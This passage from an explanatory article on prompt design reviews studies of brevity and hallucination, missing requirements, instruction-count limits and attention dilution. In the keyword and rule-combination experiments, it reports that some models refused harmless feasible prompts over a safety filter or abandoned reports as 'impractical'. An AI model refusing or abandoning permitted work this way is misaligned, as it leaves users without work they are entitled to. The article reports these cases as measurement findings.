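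These models date from 2025 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) tested newer ones, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that they resisted hallucination little or no better than models from 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that a user stated outright, but had no significant advantage when the false claim was a premise of the question. The weakness that brevity made worse was therefore still present in late 2025, but the update didn't repeat the comparison between neutral and brief instructions, so it is unknown whether brevity still made it worse.

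### When brevity improves accuracy

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found the opposite effect on a different kind of task. Hakim first ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from standard tests of mathematics, science, common sense and reading. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of these problems. Hakim then tested seven models on those 115 problems with three prompts: the normal one, one asking for a brief answer (for instance a letter and one sentence), and one asking for the answer alone.

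| Condition | Accuracy of the four large models | Their median response length |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40.2% | 197 tokens |
| Brief | 66.5% | 78 tokens |
| Answer only | 61.7% | 57 tokens |

The three small models, by contrast, scored about three points lower with the brief prompt. Hakim concludes that large models elaborate too much on simple problems and make errors in the process.

The size of the gain is misleading because Hakim selected problems on which large models had done badly with the normal prompt. Almost any change to the prompt would probably raise their scores on these problems, just as students chosen because they did badly on one exam tend to do better on the next. The experiment provides no evidence about the other 92% of problems, where brevity might have done harm. Hakim acknowledges a related problem, that the large models chosen for the second test started with an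 unusually big deficit, and calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound.

Scoring may also account for some of the gain. Responses were cut off at 512 tokens, and a program marked a response wrong if it couldn't extract an answer. Asking for "just the letter" makes the answer easier to extract. Hakim checked 200 responses by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% correctly, but that sample wasn't limited to the 115 problems where long answers were the suspected cause of failure.

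The gap between small and large models didn't shrink on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Hakim suggests that elaboration helps on these questions because the model must combine several sentences. A simpler explanation is that the "brief" prompt, which allowed ten words and a reason, permitted a longer answer than the normal prompt, which asked for only "Yes" or "No".

The two findings on brevity can both be true, because the tests reward different responses. Every problem in Hakim's set had a correct letter, number or yes-or-no answer, and declining earned nothing, so extra text mattered only if it led the model towards or away from that answer. Many of the Phare questions had no correct answer, and the model had to reject the question. Asking for brevity there pushes the model towards the wrong kind of reply. The errors also differ, since an arithmetic slip isn't a fabrication.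 No experiment here varied brevity on both kinds of question with the same models, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

### Long answers as a warning sign

Evidence that wrong answers tend to be longer may seem to favour brevity. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of hallucination detection methods, examined answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to short factual questions. A randomly chosen hallucinated answer was longer than a randomly chosen correct one roughly 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On Mistral, answer length alone detected hallucinations about as well as several complex detectors, but on Llama four of the five detectors did clearly better on average.

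Part of this pattern may come from how the study labelled answers. It counted refusals as hallucinations, and a polite refusal is much longer than a correct answer such as a name or a year. The prompts also asked for concise answers, which the models often failed to give, so answer length partly measures how well the model followed that instruction.

Even if the pattern is real, length might not cause the errors. *The Illusion of Progress* offers two other explanations. A model that has started on a false answer may add detail to keep it coherent, or its first error may lead to others. In the first case, a shorter answer would still contain the mistake, because the mistake comes before the extra detail. In the second, stopping early would prevent the later errors but not the first. Hakim's experiment is better evidence about cause because it changed the length deliberately. The large models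 did almost five points worse when they had to give the answer alone than when they could add a sentence or a few steps of working.

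## What happens when a prompt leaves requirements out?

A model often meets a requirement that the prompt leaves out. When it doesn't, usually nothing in the answer shows that something is missing. Stating the requirement makes the model more likely to meet it, but a long list of requirements makes the model less likely to meet each one.

In a typical case from Yang and colleagues, the prompt for a travel assistant mentions neither visas nor weather. A user asks for a seven-day trip to China in July, and the model produces an itinerary from Beijing to Xi'an to Shanghai that satisfies everything in the prompt. Whether it also covers visas and weather depends on the model's default behaviour. If it omits the weather, the traveller may book outdoor activities for days of heavy rain.

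### Stated and unstated requirements

To measure how often this happens, Yang and colleagues compiled 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code. About a third came from prompts already in use. GPT-4o proposed the rest by imagining failures or finding faults in sample answers, and human annotators picked out the important ones.

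Each test prompt included 10 of a task's 20 requirements, in rotation, so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. A short program or a language model then checked each answer against all 20. A person reviewed 1,095 of these verdicts and found 95.6% of them correct.

Accuracy on a requirement was 22.6% lower on average when the prompt didn't state it, and 93.1% lower in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the three models (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B) met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

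| Type of requirement | Share that models almost always met without being told |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every answer | 53.2% |
| Applies only in some situations | 22.9% |

Format requirements such as opening with a summary suit most tasks, so models have probably learned in training to meet them by default. A conditional requirement, such as a warning about weather that could close a hiking trail, matters only for certain requests. The figure for conditional requirements is probably too high, because the checker counted a requirement as met whenever it didn't apply. For example, a model that never mentioned visas would still pass on every domestic trip.

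These rates also depend on the task. For health advice and lesson planning, which Yang and colleagues tested separately, models reliably filled in only 25.1% of unstated requirements.

Developers tend to write down the requirements that models are most likely to meet anyway. Of the requirements taken from existing prompts, 65.2% were almost always met even when the prompt left them out, and only 14.3% were conditional.

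Relying on a model's default behavior is also risky because an update can change it. When the prompt didn't ask for answers that were easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce them than the May version. Across all the updates tested, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones.

### Why gaps go unnoticed

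Developers usually find a missing requirement by reading sample answers until one looks wrong. Yang and colleagues calculate how many they would have to read. Let q be the chance that a given example reveals the gap. It is the product of three probabilities: that the requirement applies, that the model violates it, and that the developer notices. If the examples are independent, all N of them fail to reveal the gap with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. For a 95% chance of finding it, the developer needs

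N = log(0.05) / log(1 − q)

Suppose the weather warning applies to 20% of requests, the model omits it in half of those cases, and the developer notices every omission. Then q is 0.1, and the developer has to read about 29 answers. If the model omits it in only 5% of those cases, q is 0.01 and the number rises to about 300.

Running the same prompt several times and comparing the answers doesn't reliably reveal that a requirement is missing. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), a study of coding models, leaving details out of a task made the answers 2.79 times as inconsistent on average, but on many tasks the models chose the same interpretation every time. Developers also can't count on a model to tell them what is missing. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports that on two sets of incomplete prompts, models almost never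 detected that information was missing. Rewriting those prompts automatically barely helped, because the missing information has to come from the user.

### Stating everything

Stating every requirement in the prompt can make a model less likely to meet any given one. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements stated together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

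Some of the losses occur because requirements conflict. In 11.4% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered accuracy on the other by more than 5%. For example, an explanation of code written for someone with little coding knowledge tends to skip error handling and software dependencies. Accuracy on such requirements fell by up to 41.1%. A more capable model would handle some of these conflicts better, but the developer may still have to decide which requirement matters more.

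Models also followed other requirements less accurately, even without an obvious conflict. Accuracy fell by 63.9% for Llama on mentioning the availability of transport, and by 81.3% for GPT-4o on using analogies and examples. Yang and colleagues attribute these losses to the models' limited ability to follow instructions, since a longer list makes it easier to neglect an item.

Limited space may also explain some of them. The list for code explanations limits the answer to 500 words but also requires side effects, edge cases, error handling, a step-by-step order of execution and a usage example. All of these together may not fit, and an analogy is easy to drop. Any two of them fit easily, so a test of pairs could miss the problem.

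Figures from Yang and colleagues suggest that stating every requirement can work better than stating half of them, even though the researchers call stating everything an anti-pattern. In the health and lesson-planning tasks, models met 83.6% of stated requirements and 59.5% of unstated ones, so they would meet about 72% overall if a prompt stated ten of 20. When a prompt stated 19, they met 78.5% of those, so they would meet about 78% of all 20. The comparison is rough because the figures may not come from exactly the same models. A better prompt would leave out only the requirements that the model meets anyway, and Yang and colleagues built programs to search for such prompts.

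Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have superseded it and all the others tested here, so the exact percentages are out of date.

### Vague and detailed versions of the same task

*DETAIL Matters* removed many details at once. GPT-4 wrote 30 reasoning tasks in detail, then rewrote each in a moderately detailed and a vague version, with instructions to keep the core question but remove guidance and constraints. The detailed prompts averaged 124 tokens and the vague ones 57.

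GPT-4 answered 60% of the vague prompts correctly, 70% of the moderate ones and 83% of the detailed ones. The figures for o3-mini were 34%, 51% and 68%. Using detailed prompts instead of vague ones raised accuracy by 47 percentage points for mathematical problems, 36 for logic puzzles and 29 for questions about code, but only 8 for common sense and 2 for decision-making.

These results are weak evidence about missing requirements. No one checked the tasks or the rewritten versions by hand. Removing a constraint from a mathematical problem can change its answer or leave it without one, yet GPT-3.5 graded the responses against a single answer per task. Some of the 47-point gain may therefore come from vague questions that had become unanswerable. The detailed versions also included guidance on how to solve the problem, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that guidance from the effect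 of stating the requirements.

The measure of specificity was perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. The detailed prompts scored 45.7 and the vague ones 18.9, but an odd metaphor also raises perplexity without ruling out any answers. The study used only six tasks of each type and reported no confidence intervals, so the small gains for common sense and decision-making could easily be noise.

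The coding experiment by Zi and colleagues is more convincing because it used hidden tests, not a language model, to check whether each program worked. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 28% of a set of simple Python problems when given only the opening line of the function and any code that came before it. The rate rose to 80% with a 50-word description, 86% with 100 words and 92% with 200 words, then fell to 86% with the full description. On harder parallel programming problems, the rate kept rising, from 80% at 200 words to 97% with the full description.

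Longer descriptions more often specified the inputs and outputs, unusual cases and the steps of the solution. Zi and colleagues suggest that these details cause the improvement, but didn't test them separately. GPT-4.1 also wrote the full descriptions with access to a correct solution, so they contained more of the answer than an ordinary list of requirements would. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this experiment.

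### What recent models still need to be told

More capable models still fail to meet requirements they can't infer. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models decision problems such as choosing an apartment for a group. The model had to choose an option, ask a question or, if no option met the conditions, propose the cheapest permitted change to them. A program checked both the decision and the accompanying content.

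With the original prompts, GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time, but only 50.8% of its responses were fully correct. When the prompts spelled out the required content, 94.4% were fully correct. The same change raised the share of fully correct responses from 32.2% to 87.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 50.8% to 95.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Most of this gain came from telling the models what the checker required. GPT-6 Astra correctly recognised the need for a change in all 720 problems where the conditions had to be changed, but every response failed because it left a required field empty or omitted it. Some responses put the resulting choice in a different field, and the original wording hadn't consistently specified the right one. Models can guess common formatting conventions, as Yang and colleagues found, but not the field names a particular program requires.

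Other requirements are so ordinary that people rarely think to write them down. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment. Silencing the phone completely follows the instruction, but the user may expect calls from emergency contacts to get through.

In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied the unstated requirement that the user should be able to understand the reply. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as search or file editing. Eight models worked as agents on long research and business projects, and 54% of their 480 replies failed. Most of the failed replies referred to things the user had never seen. One reply from Claude Opus 5 cited papers as "R07" and "R09", labels from a search tool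 that only the agent had used.

Jiang and colleagues then tried two additions to the prompt. A notice that the user had seen only the conversation lowered the failure rate from 52% to 50%, a difference small enough to be chance. Repeating the notice with a list of what the reply must contain, including a definition of every unfamiliar name, lowered it to 43%. Omissions of key results also fell, from 0.68 to 0.54 per reply. Stating the requirement apparently worked better than giving the model a fact from which it could have worked it out. But the list came just before the reply, while the notice was in the system prompt, so position may have contributed.

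### When the missing requirement is a rule

The type of missing information determines whether the user is likely to notice. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed different parts of the instructions for 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder. They tested five models, each with four programs for running agents.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the rules | Did both |
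|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background information missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the prompt left out the goal, most agents didn't finish the task, which a user would soon notice. Agents that weren't given the rules finished as often as before, but they broke at least one rule in every task they finished. An agent could set all the permissions correctly and still fail because it had opened a prohibited file.

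The success rate was zero partly because Huang and colleagues deliberately provided tools that broke the unstated rules. Agents could have asked what they were allowed to do but rarely did. Huang and colleagues estimate that fully answering the agents' questions would have raised the success rate to only 3.2%.

*FDE-Gym*, by a different team (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), tests agents on longer projects in which asking questions is central. The agent improves a working system for a simulated customer and can question the customer's staff, who give scripted answers. In one project, a vice president at a drilling company wants a daily summary email and a chat box. The real problem is code that attributes the wrong delays to a contractor, which holds up the company's compensation claims. The vice president has declared that part of the system out of scope.

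A score of 0 means the customer is no better off, and a score of 1 means the result is as good as a solution written by experts. The benchmark deducts a charge for the staff's time. The table shows how the three leading models scored on the same 20 projects as the instructions became less informative.

| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem, rules and scoring method | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
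| Problem only | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Vague request | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Customer's original request, which may target the wrong problem | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Withholding the rules lowered these models' scores by 0.28 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.39. Making the request vague and then possibly misdirected lowered them by only another 0.04, with an interval of −0.03 to 0.14. The FDE-Gym researchers had expected misunderstanding the problem to do the most damage. They suggest that an agent searching for the rules also discovers what the customer needs. Weaker models, however, lost more at the later stages. Claude Haiku 4.5's score, for instance, fell from −0.11 with the problem stated to −0.25 with the original request.

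The agents had to ask many more questions to make up for the missing rules. The leading models asked 3.9 to 7.0 questions per project when the instructions included the rules, and 11.3 to 13.0 when they didn't. The charge for staff time rose from 0.07–0.10 to 0.18–0.24, which accounts for a substantial part of the 0.28. Experts set these charges by judgement, and the agents weren't explicitly told about them.

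The drop of 0.28 would probably be smaller for an ordinary prompt. With few exceptions, the benchmark includes only projects in which following the request literally scores 0.2 or less, so the missing rules were almost certain to matter. The fullest instructions explained how the result would be scored, and removing that explanation may also have lowered scores.

Models fell short even with complete information. With every rule stated, none scored above 0.82 on average. Across all 95 projects with the original requests, one of the leading models obtained every key fact from the staff in 73 cases, but achieved at least 80% of the experts' improvement in only 27 of them. In the other 46, the agents had the facts they needed but didn't turn them into a good enough system.

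## How many instructions can a model follow at once?

How many instructions a model can follow at once depends on what they require and whether the answer has to satisfy all of them. When asked to include 5,000 specific words in a business report, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, missed only about 1% of them. In a different test, which gave the same model seven rules of different kinds, fewer than half of its answers satisfied all seven.

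### Keeping each rule and keeping all of them

Suppose that a model keeps each rule with probability p, and that breaking one rule doesn't affect its chance of breaking another. The probability that it keeps all N rules is then

pᴺ

If a model has a 99% chance of keeping each rule, independently of the others, it keeps all of 10 rules 90% of the time, all of 80 rules 45% of the time, and all of 160 rules 20% of the time. Its adherence, the average share of rules it keeps, is 99% in every case. To keep all 80 rules in 95% of its answers, it could break only about one rule in 1,600.

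Which measure matters depends on how people use the answer. Someone who reads a draft and adds a missing item benefits from high adherence, but a program that rejects a file over a single mistake needs a high perfect-response rate.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave ten models writing tasks with one to ten rules, such as including a keyword or avoiding commas. They used the same tasks for each number of rules and combined only compatible rules. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, quotes their figures for GPT-4o, which followed a rule 94% of the time when the prompt contained only one and 85% of the time when it contained ten. It followed all ten in 21% of its answers, close to the 20% that the formula gives for a p of 0.85.

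If p had stayed at 0.94, the formula would give a perfect-response rate of 54%. The rate therefore fell both because small risks compound and because each rule became harder to follow as the list grew.

Harada and colleagues also show why it matters how the answers are checked. They compared GPT-4o's verdicts with a program's verdicts, which they treat as correct.

| Rules in the prompt | Perfect responses according to the program | Perfect responses according to GPT-4o |
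|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

With ten rules, the judge tripled the apparent success rate. These figures imply that it passed at least 56% of the faulty answers at both lengths. The inflation grew because there were more faulty answers to pass, so a judge like this misses the most failures where the model fails most. The compounding formula applies to judges too. A judge that is right about each rule 95% of the time, independently, will be right about all ten only 60% of the time. A newer judge would probably do better than GPT-4o, but small differences between models on long lists are hard to trust unless a program checked the answers.

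### From 10 rules to 160

In Eliav's experiment with longer lists, five models wrote short essays under rules that a program could check. Five rules were the same every time: a word-count range, a set number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and no exclamation marks. Each of the other rules required or prohibited a particular word. Eliav wrote the list in four formats and put it in either the system prompt or the user's message. The models wrote 4,800 essays in total. The table gives the perfect-response rates, averaged over formats and positions.

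| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| *Formula's prediction for Sonnet 5* | *93.8%* | *88%* | *77%* | *60%* | *36%* |

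The last row shows what would have happened if each rule had stayed as easy for Sonnet 5 as it was in the list of 10, but the actual fall was far steeper. By the same formula, its chance of breaking any given rule rose from 0.6% in a list of 10 to 1.4% in a list of 20 and 3.5% in a list of 40, even though the average rule probably became easier. The five fixed rules, which Eliav describes as the harder kind, made up half of the shortest list but only 3% of the longest.

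Clustered failures can't explain the steep fall. If the broken rules were concentrated in a few essays, the share of perfect essays would be higher than the formula predicts.

A likelier explanation is that the rules interfere with each other. With 80 rules, the model has to follow 75 instructions about particular words while keeping the essay within a fixed length and number of paragraphs. Eliav found that the collapse by 80 rules appeared even when only the five fixed rules were counted. Sonnet 5 had kept all five in at least 93.8% of its essays when the list was short. Adding rules about words evidently made these five much harder to keep, perhaps because the required words pushed essays over the length limit.

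Adding instructions had a starker effect in Harada and colleagues' coding tasks. Kutomanov points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a limit of 79 characters per line 97% of the time when it was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 99% to 20%. Two of the other rules required a standard licence notice and explanatory text in each function, both of which can easily produce long lines. The share of programs that worked stayed fairly stable as the number of style rules grew.

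It is hard to say what these experiments measure because they apply many instructions to the same text. A longer list may exceed what the model can keep track of, or it may make the text harder for anyone to write. Both effects could also have contributed to the result of the last section's test, which placed 19 requirements on one answer.

Eliav advises developers to redesign a prompt, instead of rewording it, once it has about 40 simultaneous instructions. This is reasonable advice for a short text that must satisfy every rule, but it is probably too strict for a system prompt in which most rules are conditional. A travel assistant with 40 instructions may need only ten of them for any one question, although it still has to identify which ones apply.

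### Hundreds of keywords, then thousands

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested much longer lists by using only one kind of rule. In their benchmark, IFScale, a model writes a business report that must include between 10 and 500 exact words, which come from companies' annual filings. They tested 20 models, with five runs at each length, and measured adherence. These are four of the results:

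| Model | 10 words | 50 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 82.8% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline as the number of required words grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, both reasoning models, stayed nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then dropped, though no model did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at 500 words. GPT-4.1 lost accuracy at a roughly steady rate. GPT-4o fell quickly and then levelled off, as did several small models, which ended up including only 7% to 15% of the words.

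Gemini 2.5 Pro's adherence at 100 words was 98.4%, but if the misses were independent, only about one report in five would have contained every required word.

Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguish between leaving out a required word and using a variant of it, such as "accountable" for "accountability". As the lists of required words grew, omissions came to make up most of the errors. With a list of 500 words, Llama 4 Scout made 35 omissions for every variant, and o3 made about six for every variant.

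Most models still wrote coherent reports when given long lists of required words, according to another model that graded them, but o3 and o4-mini did not. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word would have had to be a required one. The grader's results probably understate the difficulty of the task, but they suggest that a model can follow more rules at the expense of coherence. The adherence figures also come from a favourable selection of answers, because the researchers retried a prompt whenever a model refused, listed the words or wrote an incoherent report.

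Newer models have overtaken these results. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment by a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems. Arize first reran three of the original models and got similar curves, with differences of up to about 10 points at 500 words. It then found that newer models included all 500 words, so it enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000:

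- DeepSeek V4 Pro started to miss words at about 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000.
- Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words at 5,000. It also refused many prompts outright, apparently because some combinations of words looked dangerous to a safety filter.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000 words. Beyond that, it often spent its whole output allowance on internal reasoning and wrote little or no report.
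- GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words at lengths up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000. It sometimes stopped partway through a long report and explained that the request was impractical.

The number of keywords a leading model can handle has therefore risen about tenfold in a year. The exact limits are less certain, since Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek across all lengths. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 keywords still lacks 50. Arize argues that very long lists of instructions are now practical, but acknowledges that including keywords is only a proxy for following other kinds of instruction.

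### Why seven rules can be harder than 500 keywords

The proxy is poor for rules that affect the whole text. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 36 kinds of rule, in lists of 1 to 12. Some rules concerned a single word, while others set the number of sentences, banned a letter of the alphabet or required each sentence to be longer than the one before. One program checked compliance with every rule, and another excluded combinations that no text could satisfy.

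The perfect-response rate dropped below 50% at seven rules for GPT-5.5 and at six for Claude 4.7 Opus. For the other 13 models, it did so at four rules or fewer. The type of rule made a large difference, as these averages over all the models show:

| Rule | Kept when it was the only rule | Kept on average in lists of 1 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| A set number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| A set number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
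| A bulleted list | 99% | 67% |
| Certain required words | 98% | 80% |
| No digits | 99% | 83% |
| One prohibited word | 98% | 90% |

Models could follow each of the six rules almost perfectly in isolation, so the differences come from combining them with others. Vasileva found that compliance fell most for rules a model has to track throughout the text. For example, meeting a set number of paragraphs depends on everything the model writes, while a required word can go anywhere and the rule stays met once the word is written. IFScale uses required-word rules, which helps to explain why GPT-5.5 can handle thousands of them.

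Vasileva also tested whether a model that broke one rule was more likely to break another. The correlation was usually weak, averaging 0.07. It was strong only between rules that depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. Vasileva concludes that compounding causes the collapse, rather than interference between particular pairs of rules.

Compounding is only part of the explanation, because the average chance of following a rule also fell, from about 71% for a single rule to 41% in a list of eight. Adding rules made the others harder to follow, even if no particular pair was responsible.

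The formula works only with the probabilities for a particular model and particular rules, not with averages across models. Across all models, adherence with eight rules averaged 41%, and the formula would give a perfect-response rate of less than 0.1% (0.41 to the power of eight). The actual rate was 5.7%. Averaging over unequal models can cause a gap like this. If one model keeps each of eight rules 90% of the time and another keeps none, their average adherence is 45%. The first model still satisfies all eight rules in 43% of its answers, so the average perfect-response rate is about 22%.

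The test setup made some of the measured limits too low. When Vasileva raised the maximum output from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about half of the feasible prompts they failed, so those failures partly reflect caution. Many of the rules also resemble word puzzles more than instructions a developer would write.

Even when the instructions are more ordinary, models often fail to follow all of them. Kutomanov cites AgentIF, a benchmark of prompts from real products with about 12 conditions each. The best model tested satisfied every condition in fewer than 30% of cases.

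Vasileva tried three ways of raising the limit, each on three models. Telling the model to plan first made no consistent difference. Having it check and revise its answer, or letting it make five attempts, raised the limit by one or two rules at most. Making five attempts is useful only if someone can identify the successful one. The extra attempts also helped much less than they would have if each had been independent, because the models tended to fail repeatedly on the same prompts.

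When two rules contradict each other, a model has to break one, and its choice can be predictable. Vasileva wrote 444 impossible prompts, including some that required a word containing a banned letter. The models included the required word 73% of the time and never avoided the banned letter. A prompt writer who cares more about the ban would have to state that in the prompt.

### Measuring the effect of list length alone

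All of these tests apply every rule to one meaningful text, so a longer list also makes the text harder to write. Kutomanov avoids this by giving the model a text of random short nouns and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", meaning the model must replace every "lake" with "stone". Following one rule doesn't restrict how the model can follow another, and a program can compute the correct word for every position.

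Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini 2,958 of these tasks, with up to 256 rules each and more than 640,000 words to replace in total. Kutomanov used the results to derive a measure called instruction capacity, the number of rules at which the chance of a correct replacement falls to a chosen level when every other source of difficulty is at its minimum. At the 95% level, GPT-4o mini's capacity is about 37–38 rules, but only 18–19 if every word in the text needs replacing.

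These figures come from a statistical model of the odds of a correct replacement. Doubling the length of the list multiplies the odds by about 0.65 if nothing else changes. Odds of 19 to 1, or 95%, would fall to about 12 to 1, or 92.5%. A rule's position makes almost no difference within the first eight places, but a position between 65th and 128th multiplies the odds by about 0.37. To find the capacity, Kutomanov adds up the effect of each further rule until the chance of success falls to 95%.

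Capacity is therefore a calculated standard for comparing models. It assumes conditions that can't all hold in one task, including a short text in which few words need replacing. With 38 rules, a text must have at least 608 words to keep the replaced words to one in 16, but GPT-4o mini's accuracy began to fall at roughly 270 words.

The number of rules is also a poor guide to accuracy by itself. With eight rules, GPT-4o mini got about half of the replacements right in a text that used only eight different words, but nearly all of them right in one that used 64, even though that text was longer. This is probably because it had to apply a rule at every word in the first text, but only at every eighth word, on average, in the second.

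Longer lists reduced reliability even when the rules didn't compete with each other, which is the most useful result for ordinary prompts. The figure of 37–38 replacement rules doesn't apply to other kinds of instruction. In IFScale, GPT-4o mini included 94% of the required words when there were ten and 66% when there were 50, so it fell below 95% with far fewer keywords than replacement rules. An instruction such as "write for a beginner" is even harder to count this way, because it affects every sentence and has no single correct result.

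The figure also does not carry over to newer models. Kutomanov measured only GPT-4o mini, which dates from July 2024. The gains Arize found on keywords suggest that current models would have a much higher capacity, but that remains to be tested.

### Order, placement and format

Putting the most important rules first may help when the list is long. Jaroslawicz and colleagues compared the error rate for the last third of each list with that for the first third. On short lists, the models made too few errors for order to matter. The bias towards early words peaked at around 150–200 words. At 250 words, o3 missed words from the last third 2.3 times as often as words from the first. Beyond 300 words, the ratio for most models fell to between 1.0 and 1.5, because they were missing words from every part of the list.

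Evidence on whether a rule's position matters in shorter lists is mixed. Vasileva shuffled the rules and found almost no link between a rule's position and whether a model kept it, which fits Kutomanov's result for the first eight places. *Deconstructing instruction-following*, a study of five models with up to 20 rules, reports that position did matter. Kutomanov describes an earlier test with 3 to 20 required words, in which GPT-4 favoured early words and the smaller LLaMA3-8b favoured late ones. In an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, which Kutomanov also describes, models did better when the hardest rules came first. Moving the hardest rule to the top is easy to try, but its effect will depend on the model.

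The effect of where the whole list goes also varies by model. With 160 rules, Eliav found that moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised adherence by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered adherence by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Repeating the rules may be more useful than moving them. According to Kutomanov, Mittal found in 2026 that repeating instructions at the end of the prompt often restored the rate at which models followed every instruction to 90–100%, though with no more than five instructions at once.

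Format mattered less for most models. Eliav wrote the same rules as a list in Markdown (a simple notation for headings and bullets), as plain lines, as prose and as a table. No format was reliably best, and the collapse by 80 rules occurred with all four. Qwen 35B did slightly better with plain lines than with Markdown at most lengths, by up to 4.8 points.

Gemini Flash was the exception. With 40 rules, its adherence was 18 points lower when the rules were in prose than when they were in plain lines, and it was also much lower when they were in a table. Many of the affected answers contained no essay, only a fragment of what seemed to be a check of the rules.

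## Why do models use long inputs unevenly?

Recent models can find a clearly worded fact almost anywhere in a very long text. They do worse when the question and the fact use different words, when the text contains similar but wrong entries, or when they have to reason from what they find. How a model moves information between tokens suggests several possible causes, and some experiments can distinguish between them.

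### How attention works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called a vector. In "The embassy raised the fee and then raised it again", the vector for "it" is of little use until it has picked up information from "fee". Attention is the operation that brings in this information:

1. The model computes a query vector from the current token, and a key vector and a value vector from every token up to that point. Roughly, the query represents what the current token needs, a key represents what another token offers, and a value is the information that token passes on.
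2. It compares the query q with each key kᵢ by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of the key, gives a score: sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d.
3. A formula called softmax converts the scores into weights: wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).
4. The model multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always sum to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. Softmax also gives every token some weight, even if it is irrelevant.

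These small weights add up in a long text. Suppose that one relevant token scores 8 higher than each of n others. Its weight is then

w = 1 / (1 + n·e⁻⁸)

The attention weight on a relevant token falls as the number of other tokens grows, an effect called dilution. With 1,000 other tokens, the weight is about 0.75. With 10,000 it is 0.23, and with 100,000 it is 0.03, so 97% of what attention passes on comes from irrelevant text.

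Dilution is less of a problem in a real model than in this example, partly because a real model runs many attention operations, called heads, in each of its many layers. If a single head finds the right token, that may be enough for later layers to use it. Training can also make the scores sharper. The relevant token keeps a weight of 0.75 among 100,000 tokens if its lead grows from 8 to about 12.6, and training on long texts encourages such a lead. Dilution is therefore only a hypothesis about why whole models fail, although it does follow from the formula when the scores are fixed.

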